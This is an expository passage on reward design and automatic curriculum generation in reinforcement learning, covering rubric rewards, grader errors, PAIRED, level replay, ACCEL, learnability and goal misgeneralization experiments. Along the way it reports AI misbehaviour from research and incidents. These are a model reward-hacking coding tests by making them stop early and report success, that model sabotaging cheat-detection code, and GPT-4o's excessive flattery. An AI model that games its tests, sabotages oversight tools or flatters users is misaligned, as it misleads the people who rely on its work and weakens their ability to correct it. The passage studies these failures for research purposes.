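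| Quality, judged without a rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to checking facts or avoiding faults. During training, the model met more of the content criteria (from 27.6 to 42.5 percent) and slightly fewer of those for correctness and restraint. Its answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

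The researchers point out that this is a correlation. They didn't run the natural test, which would be to train another model on rubrics that give more weight to faults, and they trained only one model per setting. The judges without rubrics were also AI models. Some readers might accept a longer answer if it is more complete, but few would want a less accurate medical answer.

A language model wrote the training rubrics, so the experiment doesn't directly show a human expert's omission passing into an AI. The HealthBench results come closer because physicians wrote its rubrics, though Mahmoud and colleagues used them only for testing. With the better grader, the trained model's score on those rubrics rose until the end of training. Yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on HealthBench too, so the physicians' criteria also missed much of what had got worse. Those criteria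 were weighted more evenly than the model-written ones, but 76 percent of the weight still went to things an answer should contain. A direct test would require training a model on clinicians' rubrics and having clinicians look for errors that the rubrics left out.

Researchers have proposed two repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't learn a template that satisfies one fixed list. This may prevent the model from exploiting the listed criteria, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

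### When the grader is wrong

A designer can break grading into sensible criteria and still train on bad scores. Before their main experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues checked several possible graders against the three strong models on 1,000 medical questions. GPT-5 wrongly gave credit on 4.4 percent of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 10.3 percent, and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 37.1 percent. The researchers note that weak graders remain common because they are much cheaper.

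Graders can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the tests it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks, rejected correct solutions. Such tests often check for one particular way of fixing a bug, which the task description may not mention. If a developer used one for training, a model that fixed the bug correctly in a different way would score zero, the same as a model that did nothing. OpenAI audited a benchmark, so its findings don't show how common such tests are in private training environments.

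In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

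Approval is often a sign of a helpful answer, so rewarding it directly is another means-as-ends error. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's standard evaluations and user trials looked good, and none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had access to the records. But OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the new reward.

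DeepSeek was more cautious with rewards of this kind. It used a model of people's preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training, because it had found that longer use could lead the model to exploit the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages within its reasoning, so the company rewarded the later model for keeping to one language. Its tests showed that this slightly reduced performance, but the company accepted the reduction because people found the result easier to read.

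### Which cases to train on

A flawed training environment can affect a model's behaviour far beyond the task it was built for. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat made the test program stop early and report success.

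Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts. The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. The environments and rewards were the same, so what the model learned from a faulty grader depended partly on how the designer described the task.

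This controlled experiment gives good evidence that flaws in an environment can cause wider harm. It doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and taught the model about the cheats beforehand.

Good behaviour can also fail to carry over to new situations if the training cases are too narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models and tested the models with fictional dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This looks like a coverage error, because a model can do well on similar cases by learning a narrow habit instead of the intended principle.

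Other training material worked better. Training a model only to advise people facing ethical dilemmas still reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. A designer who looked only at the original test could easily have concluded that practice on similar cases was enough.

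## How automatic curriculum generation works

In all these cases, people decided what the learner would practise, usually before training began. In automatic curriculum generation, a program called the *teacher* makes that decision while the learner, or *student*, trains. The teacher repeats four steps:

1. It picks a task from a given set, or generates a new one.
2. The student attempts the task and usually trains on the experience.
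3. The teacher turns the result into a score that estimates how useful more practice would be.
4. It picks high-scoring tasks more often from then on.

The scores change as the student learns, so an order emerges without anyone ranking the tasks by difficulty. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) point out that a researcher who designs a curriculum by hand must rank the tasks, decide when the student has mastered each one, and keep mixing in old tasks so the student doesn't forget them. Automatic methods differ mainly in the scoring rule that replaces these judgements.

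### Learning progress

Matiisen and colleagues score a task by how fast the student's results on it are changing. Suppose a parcel robot's success rate has risen from 40 to 60 percent on light boxes, while it has stayed at 95 percent on driving and 0 percent on full deliveries. The teacher then mostly picks light boxes. When the success rate on light boxes levels off and the first full deliveries succeed, the teacher shifts to deliveries. A fall of 20 points counts as much as a rise of 20, because it suggests the student is forgetting. The teacher also picks some tasks at random, because it would otherwise never detect changes in tasks it had stopped setting.

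In the video game *Minecraft*, this teacher chose among five tasks that people had designed, ranging from one room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. Its schedule worked about as well as a hand-tuned one, while a student that trained only on the hardest task made no progress.

Ideally, the score would measure future progress. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) defines learning progress as the student's performance after the next n curriculum decisions minus its current performance. A teacher can't observe this in advance, so it extrapolates from past performance. The method in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) compares a fast-moving average of the success rate with a slow-moving one. Averaging over a longer period makes the estimate slower to register recent changes.

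*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two ways the rule wastes practice. A student that has almost mastered an easy task still shows small changes on it, so the teacher may keep choosing it over a harder task that shows no change yet. At the start, when the student fails at everything, all tasks score zero. The teacher then spreads practice evenly, including over tasks that the student can't begin to learn until it has learned others.

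### Working backwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, vary where each attempt starts. One of their tasks is to slide a ring down a peg. A shaped reward for bringing the ring close to the bottom of the peg teaches the robot to put it down beside the peg, because the robot would first have to lift the ring away from its target. Their method rewards only success, and begins with the ring already in place:

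1. From the finished state, the program makes the robot take a few random actions, which leaves the ring slightly out of place.
2. The robot trains from these new starting points.
3. The program keeps the starting points from which the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and drops the rest.
4. It takes random actions from those it has kept, to find starting points further away, and mixes in some old ones to prevent forgetting.

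Popov's Lego-stacking arm also learned quickly when attempts began partway through the task, but its starting points came from an arm that could already do the task. Florensa and colleagues' method needs only one example of the finished state, but it also needs a simulator that can place the robot anywhere and a task that random actions can partly undo. Random actions can move a ring back up a peg, for example, but they can't put an egg back in its shell.

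### Self-play

In *self-play*, one policy sets tasks for another. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, call the two policies Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while, perhaps opening a door and switching off a light, and then stops. Bob must put everything back or, if the program resets the environment, do what Alice did. Bob loses reward for every step it takes. Apart from a scaling factor, Alice's reward is

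max(0, Bob's steps − Alice's steps)

If Bob fails, the program counts all the remaining time as Bob's steps. With a limit of 80 steps, the rewards might be:

| Outcome | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob succeeds quickly | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bob succeeds slowly | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Bob fails a short task | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Bob fails a long task | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Alice therefore gets the most reward for the shortest tasks that Bob can't do. Once Bob learns one of them, Alice no longer gets a reward for it, and training pushes Alice towards something harder. In the version where Bob repeats the task, Alice has already shown that it is possible.

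The scheme can still produce a narrow curriculum. Florensa and colleagues report that Alice may concentrate on only some of the tasks of suitable difficulty. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes a later version in which designers can add hand-written penalties for undesirable goals, which brings human judgement back into the choice of tasks.

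### Regret

Alice can only set tasks within an existing environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), the teacher designs the environment too. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as wall positions in a maze, and the teacher chooses their values. Each set of values defines one level.

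Their teacher looks for levels with high regret:

regret = best possible return on the level − the student's return on it

The *minimax regret* policy is the one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Suppose a delivery robot could follow either of two policies on three levels:

| | Open floor | Maze | Blocked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| "Head straight for the door": return | 10 | 0 | 0 |
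| "Head straight for the door": regret | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "Follow the wall": return | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| "Follow the wall": regret | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The largest regret is 6 for heading straight and 3 for following the wall, so minimax regret favours following the wall. Domain randomization can favour heading straight. If 90 percent of random levels are open floors, 5 percent are mazes and 5 percent have a blocked door, heading straight averages a return of 9.0 and following the wall only 6.6. A teacher that minimised the student's return would keep choosing the blocked door, where the student can learn nothing. Dennis and colleagues found that such a teacher put the goal out of reach in their mazes.

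They also prove that the minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if some policy does and the returns meet two conditions. Every success must earn more than every failure, and returns within each group must differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The returns in the table meet both conditions.

### PAIRED: two learners and an adversary

Dennis and colleagues call their method PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three neural networks: the *protagonist*, which is the student that the developer cares about, a second student called the *antagonist*, and an *adversary* that builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

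1. The adversary builds a level. In a maze, it places the student, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the protagonist to reduce this difference, and adjusts the antagonist and the adversary to increase it.

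On an impossible level both students earn nothing, so the adversary earns nothing either. If the students earn more for finishing sooner, the adversary earns the most from easy levels that the protagonist fails. Suppose solving a maze earns 1 minus 0.01 per step. If the antagonist solves a short maze in 10 steps and a long one in 60, and the protagonist fails both, the short maze gives a regret of 0.9 and the long one 0.4. Once the protagonist can solve the short maze, the adversary has to build something harder.

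The guarantee for PAIRED applies at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing only its own policy. The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player whose gain is the protagonist's loss. If the pair is playing its best joint response, the protagonist must be following a minimax regret policy. But *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that training neural networks this way is unlikely to reach such an equilibrium. It presents an algorithm that provably converges to an approximate, local equilibrium, although the practical version drops some of the proof's assumptions because it performs better without them.

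The adversary's task is also hard to learn, because it places dozens of obstacles before it gets a single score and then has to learn which of them affected that score. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing game, the adversary often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

### Keeping the best random levels, and editing them

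*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) avoids this problem by generating levels at random and replaying the most useful ones. Before each episode, the program decides by chance whether to try a new level or replay an old one. Afterwards, it scores the level by the error in the student's predictions of its own return. These predictions are usually accurate on levels that the student has mastered or that are far too hard, but they tend to be wrong on levels it is just starting to solve.

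A score goes out of date as the student changes, so the program also favours levels that it hasn't replayed recently. It ranks the levels by score and gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With three levels, and 30 percent of the choice depending on time since the last replay, the probabilities are:

| Rank by score | Share from score | Episodes since last replay | Share from waiting | Chance of replay |
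|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| 2 | 27% | 20 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 18% | 70 | 70% | 34% |

The lowest-ranked level is more likely to come up than the second-ranked one because it has waited longest. These odds depend heavily on the settings. In the maze experiments reported in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023), the program raised the ranking weights to the tenth power, which gives the top level about 99.9 percent of the probability assigned by score. The other levels therefore return almost entirely because of the waiting rule.

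The 2021 paper turned this into a regret-based method with two changes. The program scores levels by estimated regret, and it no longer trains the student on new random levels, but only evaluates them to decide which to keep. Training on random levels pulls the policy towards doing well on typical levels at the expense of hard ones. Without that training, the method has the same guarantee as PAIRED, again only at equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues describe the second change as counterintuitive, since the student trains on less data.

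Random search rarely finds useful levels in a large space. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), therefore builds on levels that have already proved useful. In its maze experiments, it began with empty rooms. After the student trained on a replayed level, the program made a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal. The student then attempted the edited level without training on it, and the program kept the level if its estimated regret was high enough. Over many rounds, these edits turned the empty rooms into complex mazes.

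ACCEL is based on the assumption that a small edit changes regret only slightly. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, study mazes where this assumption can fail. Each maze contains a key and a locked door, but in most random mazes the student can walk round the door and ignore the key. If one extra block closes the last way round, the student must fetch the key to get through the door. The level then requires a different skill, much as Zeng's agent needed a box to get over the highest walls.

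### Why the teacher has to estimate regret

Computing true regret requires the best possible return on every level. A low return alone doesn't show that regret is high, because it may be the best the level allows. A program can find the shortest path in a small maze, but in a harder environment, finding the best return means solving the level, which is what the student is training to do.

PAIRED uses the antagonist's return as a stand-in. Jiang and colleagues describe two others, *positive value loss* and *maximum Monte Carlo*, and Mead and colleagues add *maximised negative advantage*.

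| Stand-in | What raises the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist (PAIRED) | A second student does better | The second student may fail too |
| Positive value loss | The attempt goes better than the student predicted | Hard levels tend to go worse than predicted |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | The student once did better on this level than it now expects to | It needs at least one good attempt |
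| Maximised negative advantage | The student's prospects looked good and then got worse | Overoptimistic predictions can favour impossible levels |

All four stand-ins for regret can miss a solvable level that no student has ever solved. If the level is worth 1, its true regret is 1, the highest possible. PAIRED's estimate is 0 because the antagonist does no better than the protagonist. Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo are also 0 if the student correctly predicts that it will fail. Maximised negative advantage could in principle pick out the level, but Mead and colleagues set the score of every never-solved level to 0 because they can't tell such levels from impossible ones.

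*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that two regret estimates, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, mostly tracked the student's success rate instead of its regret, and proposed giving up on regret estimates in settings where this happens. Researchers are still proposing alternatives, including a hint-based estimate in *SPADE* (2026).

### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues instead score a level by its *learnability*,

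p(1 − p)

where p is the student's success rate on it. They took the formula from *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), which derives the underlying strategy for some simple kinds of learner. One way to read it is that p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. At a success rate of 0, learnability is 0 × 1 = 0. At 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 0.25, and at 0.9 it has fallen to 0.09.

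Their algorithm tests the student on, for example, 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the student on a mixture of these and new random levels for a while before repeating the search.

Learnability and true regret can favour different levels. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the scores are:

| Level | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
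| Solvable, but never solved so far | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Almost mastered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that could measure true regret would choose the never-solved level, while one that uses learnability would choose the level that the student solves half the time. Learnability seems the better guide in the short term, since a student that always fails gets no reward to learn from. But the never-solved level gets the same learnability score as an impossible one, so the student will learn to solve it only if practice on other levels happens to teach the missing skill.

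Both rules can favour levels where the student has nothing left to learn. If a hidden coin toss decides whether the robot succeeds, its success rate stays at 0.5 and learnability stays at the maximum. Regret on that level is 0, because the best policy also succeeds only half the time. But regret can mislead the teacher when two levels look identical to the student. If the correct door is on the left in one level and on the right in the other, the student can only guess, while a policy that knew the level would always succeed, so some regret always remains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a regret-maximising teacher can get stuck on levels where regret can't fall any further, even though the student could still improve on others. The paper's refined method keeps training on those other levels.

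Developers of language models use similar rules. In the DeepSeek example with 4 correct attempts out of 16, the standard deviation of the rewards was 0.43, and its square, 0.19, is the learnability at a success rate of 0.25. Besides filtering questions by pass rate, some training methods choose them in proportion to the variance of their rewards, according to *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026). But the success rate is an estimate. A model that solves a question 5 percent of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), which makes the question look unsolvable. Predicting the success rate from the question's text avoids some of these attempts, but *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a prediction of one half may just mean that the predictor can't tell very easy questions from very hard ones.

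### When a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

A teacher that selects useful levels also changes how often things happen in training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift* and show how it can make the student learn the wrong policy. In their example, the student walks through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the student can't tell which. The apple is correct in 70 percent of levels and earns 3, while the banana is correct in 30 percent and earns 10. The average returns are:

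- always eating the apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1;
- always eating the banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

The student should therefore eat the banana. But if the teacher selects levels so that the apple is correct in 80 percent of them, eating the apple in training earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average and eating the banana earns 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, so the student learns to eat the apple. In the real world, the student then earns 2.1 on average instead of the 3.0 it would have earned by eating the banana. The apple becomes the better choice in training when it is correct in more than 10/13 of the levels, or about 77 percent.

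A regret-based teacher can push the share that far because it favors levels where the student's regret is high. If the student always eats the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the teacher chooses more apple levels. When the student switches to apples, its regret on banana levels becomes 10, and the teacher chooses more of those instead. In the experiment, the odds changed rapidly during training, and prioritized level replay did worse than training on random levels.

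The shift does no harm if the student can find out which case it is in. If a sign in the last room showed which fruit was correct, extra practice on apple levels wouldn't distort the student's choice, as long as training still included banana levels.

The simplest fix is to let the teacher control the number of rooms but draw the correct fruit at the true odds. This worked well for the fruit, but it prevents the teacher from giving extra practice with rare events. A self-driving car may need a lot of practice on invisible ice without learning to expect ice everywhere. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects what the student learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's situation and redraws the hidden ice at the true odds, given what the car has experienced so far. The student then trains on the result of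 its action in the second simulator.

They tested the methods in a racing game, where higher returns mean driving further and faster:

| | Random levels | Level replay | Level replay, ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic amount of ice | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| Ice on 40% of the track | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |

Uncorrected level replay showed the student less ice than random levels did, probably because clear tracks allow higher returns and therefore higher regret, so a designer can't assume that a regret-based teacher will exaggerate danger. SAMPLR's correction works only if the program can set the simulator to any state and someone knows the true odds.

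### What people still choose

People choose the space of possible levels. In the ACCEL experiments, for example, they set the random mazes to have between 0 and 60 blocks. If the correct door is next to the lift in every level in the space, no scoring rule can fix that gap in coverage. Language models can now write levels, as in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), but people still decide what the model may write.

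When the teacher works with subtasks, people usually supply those as well. The method in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) measures a robot's success at each subtask and gives it more practice on the ones it is failing. The designer picks the subtasks, ideally evenly spaced events such as touching a cabinet handle. If the designer leaves out an important skill between two subtasks, the automation does not correct the omission, so the curriculum becomes ineffective and may waste training on attempts that make no progress.

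The allowed edits set another limit on which levels can appear. ACCEL could move the goal and add or remove blocks, but no sequence of those edits can put a key or a locked door into a maze. People also choose the scoring rule and its settings, such as how many new levels to try and which success rates count as too easy or too hard.

Finally, people write the reward for the task itself, and the teacher's scores depend on it. With the parcel robot's faulty pick-up reward, repeated pick-ups could earn 50 and a delivery only 6. A robot that delivers the parcel therefore has a regret of at least 44, and a teacher that could measure this regret would keep giving it such levels until it learned to exploit the pick-up reward.

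## Tests of automatic curricula

A delivery robot that has learned "take the parcel to the lift" earns full reward until it enters a building where the right door is somewhere else. A teacher that looks for high regret would favour creating such a building in training, because the robot fails there and a better policy would succeed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this kind of teacher can correct a coverage error, using two theorems and experiments with simulated mice in three kinds of maze.

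### Levels that expose a wrong goal

A *proxy goal* is an unintended goal, such as reaching the lift, that leads to much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one, as when the right door is next to the lift. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than a chosen amount C short of the best return under the true goal. Without distinguishing levels, training does not correct a robot that heads for the lift.

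Their first theorem covers training on a fixed mixture of levels, as in domain randomization. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that training may stop once the average return is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share when the system is in use. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and satisfies both

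V_train(π) ≥ best V_train − ε

V_use(π) < best V_use − βC

where V is the average return under the true goal. To see why, take a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

For example, if the correct door is away from the lift in 1 percent of training levels, a robot that always goes to the lift delivers 99 percent of its parcels. A designer who stops training at 98 percent success would see nothing wrong. In a set of buildings where the correct door is away from the lift 90 percent of the time, the same robot delivers only 10 percent.

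The second theorem is about training for minimax regret. A policy's worst-case regret is its highest average regret on any mixture of levels. If the worst-case regret of π is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve, then

V_use(π) ≥ best V_use − ε

for every mixture of levels that the environment can produce. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle act perfectly on each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. The worst-case regret of π is therefore at most ε, whichever levels it meets later. The robot that always goes to the lift doesn't qualify, because a teacher could give it nothing but distinguishing levels, where its regret is 1.

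By the first theorem, a policy with the wrong goal can pass, but training won't necessarily find one. The second theorem applies only if training gets close to minimax regret, which current methods don't guarantee. It also requires the policy to see the whole level. If the robot couldn't read the label, even the best policy would have some regret, and the guarantee would be weaker by that amount.

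### Mice, cheese and keys

The three mazes each have a true goal and a tempting proxy:

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese almost anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
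| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, a mouse that picks up every key does well, but when there are ten keys and three chests, it wastes time on keys it can't use. The reward function rewards only opening chests. A learner can therefore come to treat a means as an end even if the designer never rewarded the means.

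Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in the random mixture from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none and all. They compared domain randomization with level replay and with ACCEL, which edits useful levels to make new ones. Level replay and ACCEL each used one of two regret scores. One subtracted the student's current average return from the best return that any attempt had achieved on the level. The other computed the best possible return exactly, which in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level.

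With domain randomization, the mice pursued the proxy goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the mixture. About 1 percent was enough in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 percent, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level. The teachers generally replayed distinguishing levels far more often than random generation produced them, as the theory predicts.

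The failures under domain randomization were cases of goal misgeneralization. The mice solved ordinary levels well, and on distinguishing levels they went efficiently to the corner or the dish.

These thresholds depend on details of the set-up, so a designer can't assume that 1 or 10 percent is a safe share for another task. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers repeated the dish's position in six layers of the mouse's view of the maze to make the mouse more likely to pursue the dish. When they used only one layer, mice trained with domain randomization were much less likely to pursue the proxy goal. The researchers also cite earlier work by Langosco and colleagues, in which 2 percent was enough in a modified version of the video game *CoinRun*.

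Regret-based training took about twice as long, because the program had to test levels as well as train on them. But extra time alone didn't close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers ran domain randomization for 1,500 million steps instead of 200 million. This helped when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, but when such levels were rarer, the mice still did worse than mice trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

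Teachers that selected levels only for low returns again favoured impossible ones. In Cheese in the Corner, impossible levels made up about 80 percent of the levels these teachers stored, compared with about 18 percent of the randomly generated non-distinguishing levels. Students trained by these teachers couldn't reliably solve even ordinary mazes.

### Where the regret-based methods failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from past attempts. With only three chests in the maze, a mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance, so the best recorded return and the estimated regret both stay low. The teacher then skips the levels that would correct the mouse's goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made this worse, since it fills its store with edited copies of levels that have high estimated regret. Level replay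 used the same biased estimate but was less affected.

Level replay can only repeat levels that random generation has produced. If random generation always puts the cheese in the corner, there is never a distinguishing level to repeat. ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments, where its edits could move walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese. When the researchers allowed edits that put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL worked even though the random mixture contained no distinguishing levels. But a designer has to think of allowing such edits, and one who has only ever seen the right door next to the lift might not.

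The approach assumes that the reward function is right on the rare levels. This holds in the two cheese mazes, where the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese wherever it is. But suppose the parcel robot's reward comes from a sensor that the designer installed at the lift because the right door was always there. On a distinguishing level, the robot then earns its reward for going to the wrong place. A regret-based teacher would assign no regret to that behaviour and would correct a robot that followed the label. Minimax regret can therefore correct a coverage error but not a wrong reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may well be wrong in these unusual cases.

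### What the usual scores select

Estimated regret had already caused problems in ordinary training, where the aim was skill and there was no proxy goal. Rutherford and colleagues tested the standard scores in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that senses obstacles with a laser and must reach a goal without hitting anything. They took the best student trained with level replay and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They checked how each score varied with the student's success rate and learnability.

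The maximum Monte Carlo score did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the student had mastered often scored as highly as useful ones. The researchers suspect that the student predicts its own returns poorly, because it sees only a small part of the map at a time.

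They didn't plot the scores against true regret. In a task where only success counts, however, regret on a solvable level is roughly 1 minus the success rate, so a score that rises with success falls with regret. The correlation for maximum Monte Carlo was only slight and came from one trained student, so this plot is modest evidence. The levels that the methods stored during training are more convincing:

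| Method | Student's average success rate on stored levels | Average learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Learnability sampling | 59% | 0.22 |

The teachers that were supposed to find the student's weaknesses were mostly repeating what it could already do.

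### Random sampling against learnability

Rutherford and colleagues measured how students did on their own worst levels. They generated 10,000 random solvable levels, let each student attempt every level ten times, and picked out the ones with the lowest success rates. They then retested the student on those levels, because some would have looked hard only through bad luck.

With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success rates across all levels, but learnability sampling did better on the worst levels. With four robots sharing a map, learnability sampling beat plain random sampling, but level replay and ACCEL did not. In simple mazes, most methods were about equal on hand-designed tests, and learnability sampling was again ahead on the worst levels. A designer who looked only at average success or the hand-designed mazes would have seen little reason to prefer learnability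 sampling.

Learnability also worked better than maximum Monte Carlo as the score inside the older methods, which supports the researchers' view that the scores were the main problem. In another test, they gave the same score to every level that the student sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This cruder rule did worse than the learnability formula but still beat the older methods, so much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out mastered and impossible levels.

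Selecting levels by true regret worked well when the researchers could closely approximate it. In single-robot JaxNav, a teacher that scored levels by 1 minus the success rate matched learnability sampling if someone had removed the impossible levels beforehand. Otherwise, it favoured those levels and did poorly.

Learnability sampling needs many extra attempts to measure success rates. These added little time in JaxNav because the program can run thousands of levels in parallel. A full training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for random sampling. The extra attempts would take far longer in a slow simulator or on a real robot. The formula also assumes that an attempt either succeeds or fails. People still wrote JaxNav's reward function, which gives 4 for reaching the goal and −4 for a collision, plus small shaping rewards along the way.

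Later researchers have taken up the score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, for instance, adopts learnability because of these findings.

### When the useful levels are rare

Learnability sampling did poorly in a different set of mazes. Mead and colleagues trained students on random mazes that contained a key and a locked door, then tested them on mazes where they had to use the key. Level replay did extremely badly with either of the standard regret estimates, but much better with the researchers' own estimate, maximised negative advantage.

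Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability fails here because it depends only on whether an attempt succeeded, not on what happened along the way. Another likely reason is that few random mazes require the key, so a teacher that picks the best of a random batch has few such mazes to choose from, however well it scores them. This problem gets worse in larger mazes.

Their remedy is a teacher that builds each maze while the student explores it. When a new area comes into view, the teacher fills it in, and its reward depends on what the student does next. The teacher therefore gets more frequent feedback than PAIRED's adversary and doesn't waste effort on areas the student never sees.

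The new teacher gave the best results in the key mazes, and its lead grew as the mazes got larger. In ordinary small mazes, it only matched or slightly exceeded the replay methods. Training with the new teacher took about four times as long, and the researchers compared methods after equal numbers of student updates, so the comparison leaves out most of the time the teacher adds. The method requires a program that can determine which parts of the level the student can see, which is simple in a grid maze and much harder for a robot with a camera.

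*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the levels the agent never solves. Its method trains a classifier to predict which environment settings are feasible, instead of treating every unsolved one as impossible. *TRACED* (2025) proposes another estimate of regret.

### Looking for unfamiliar experience

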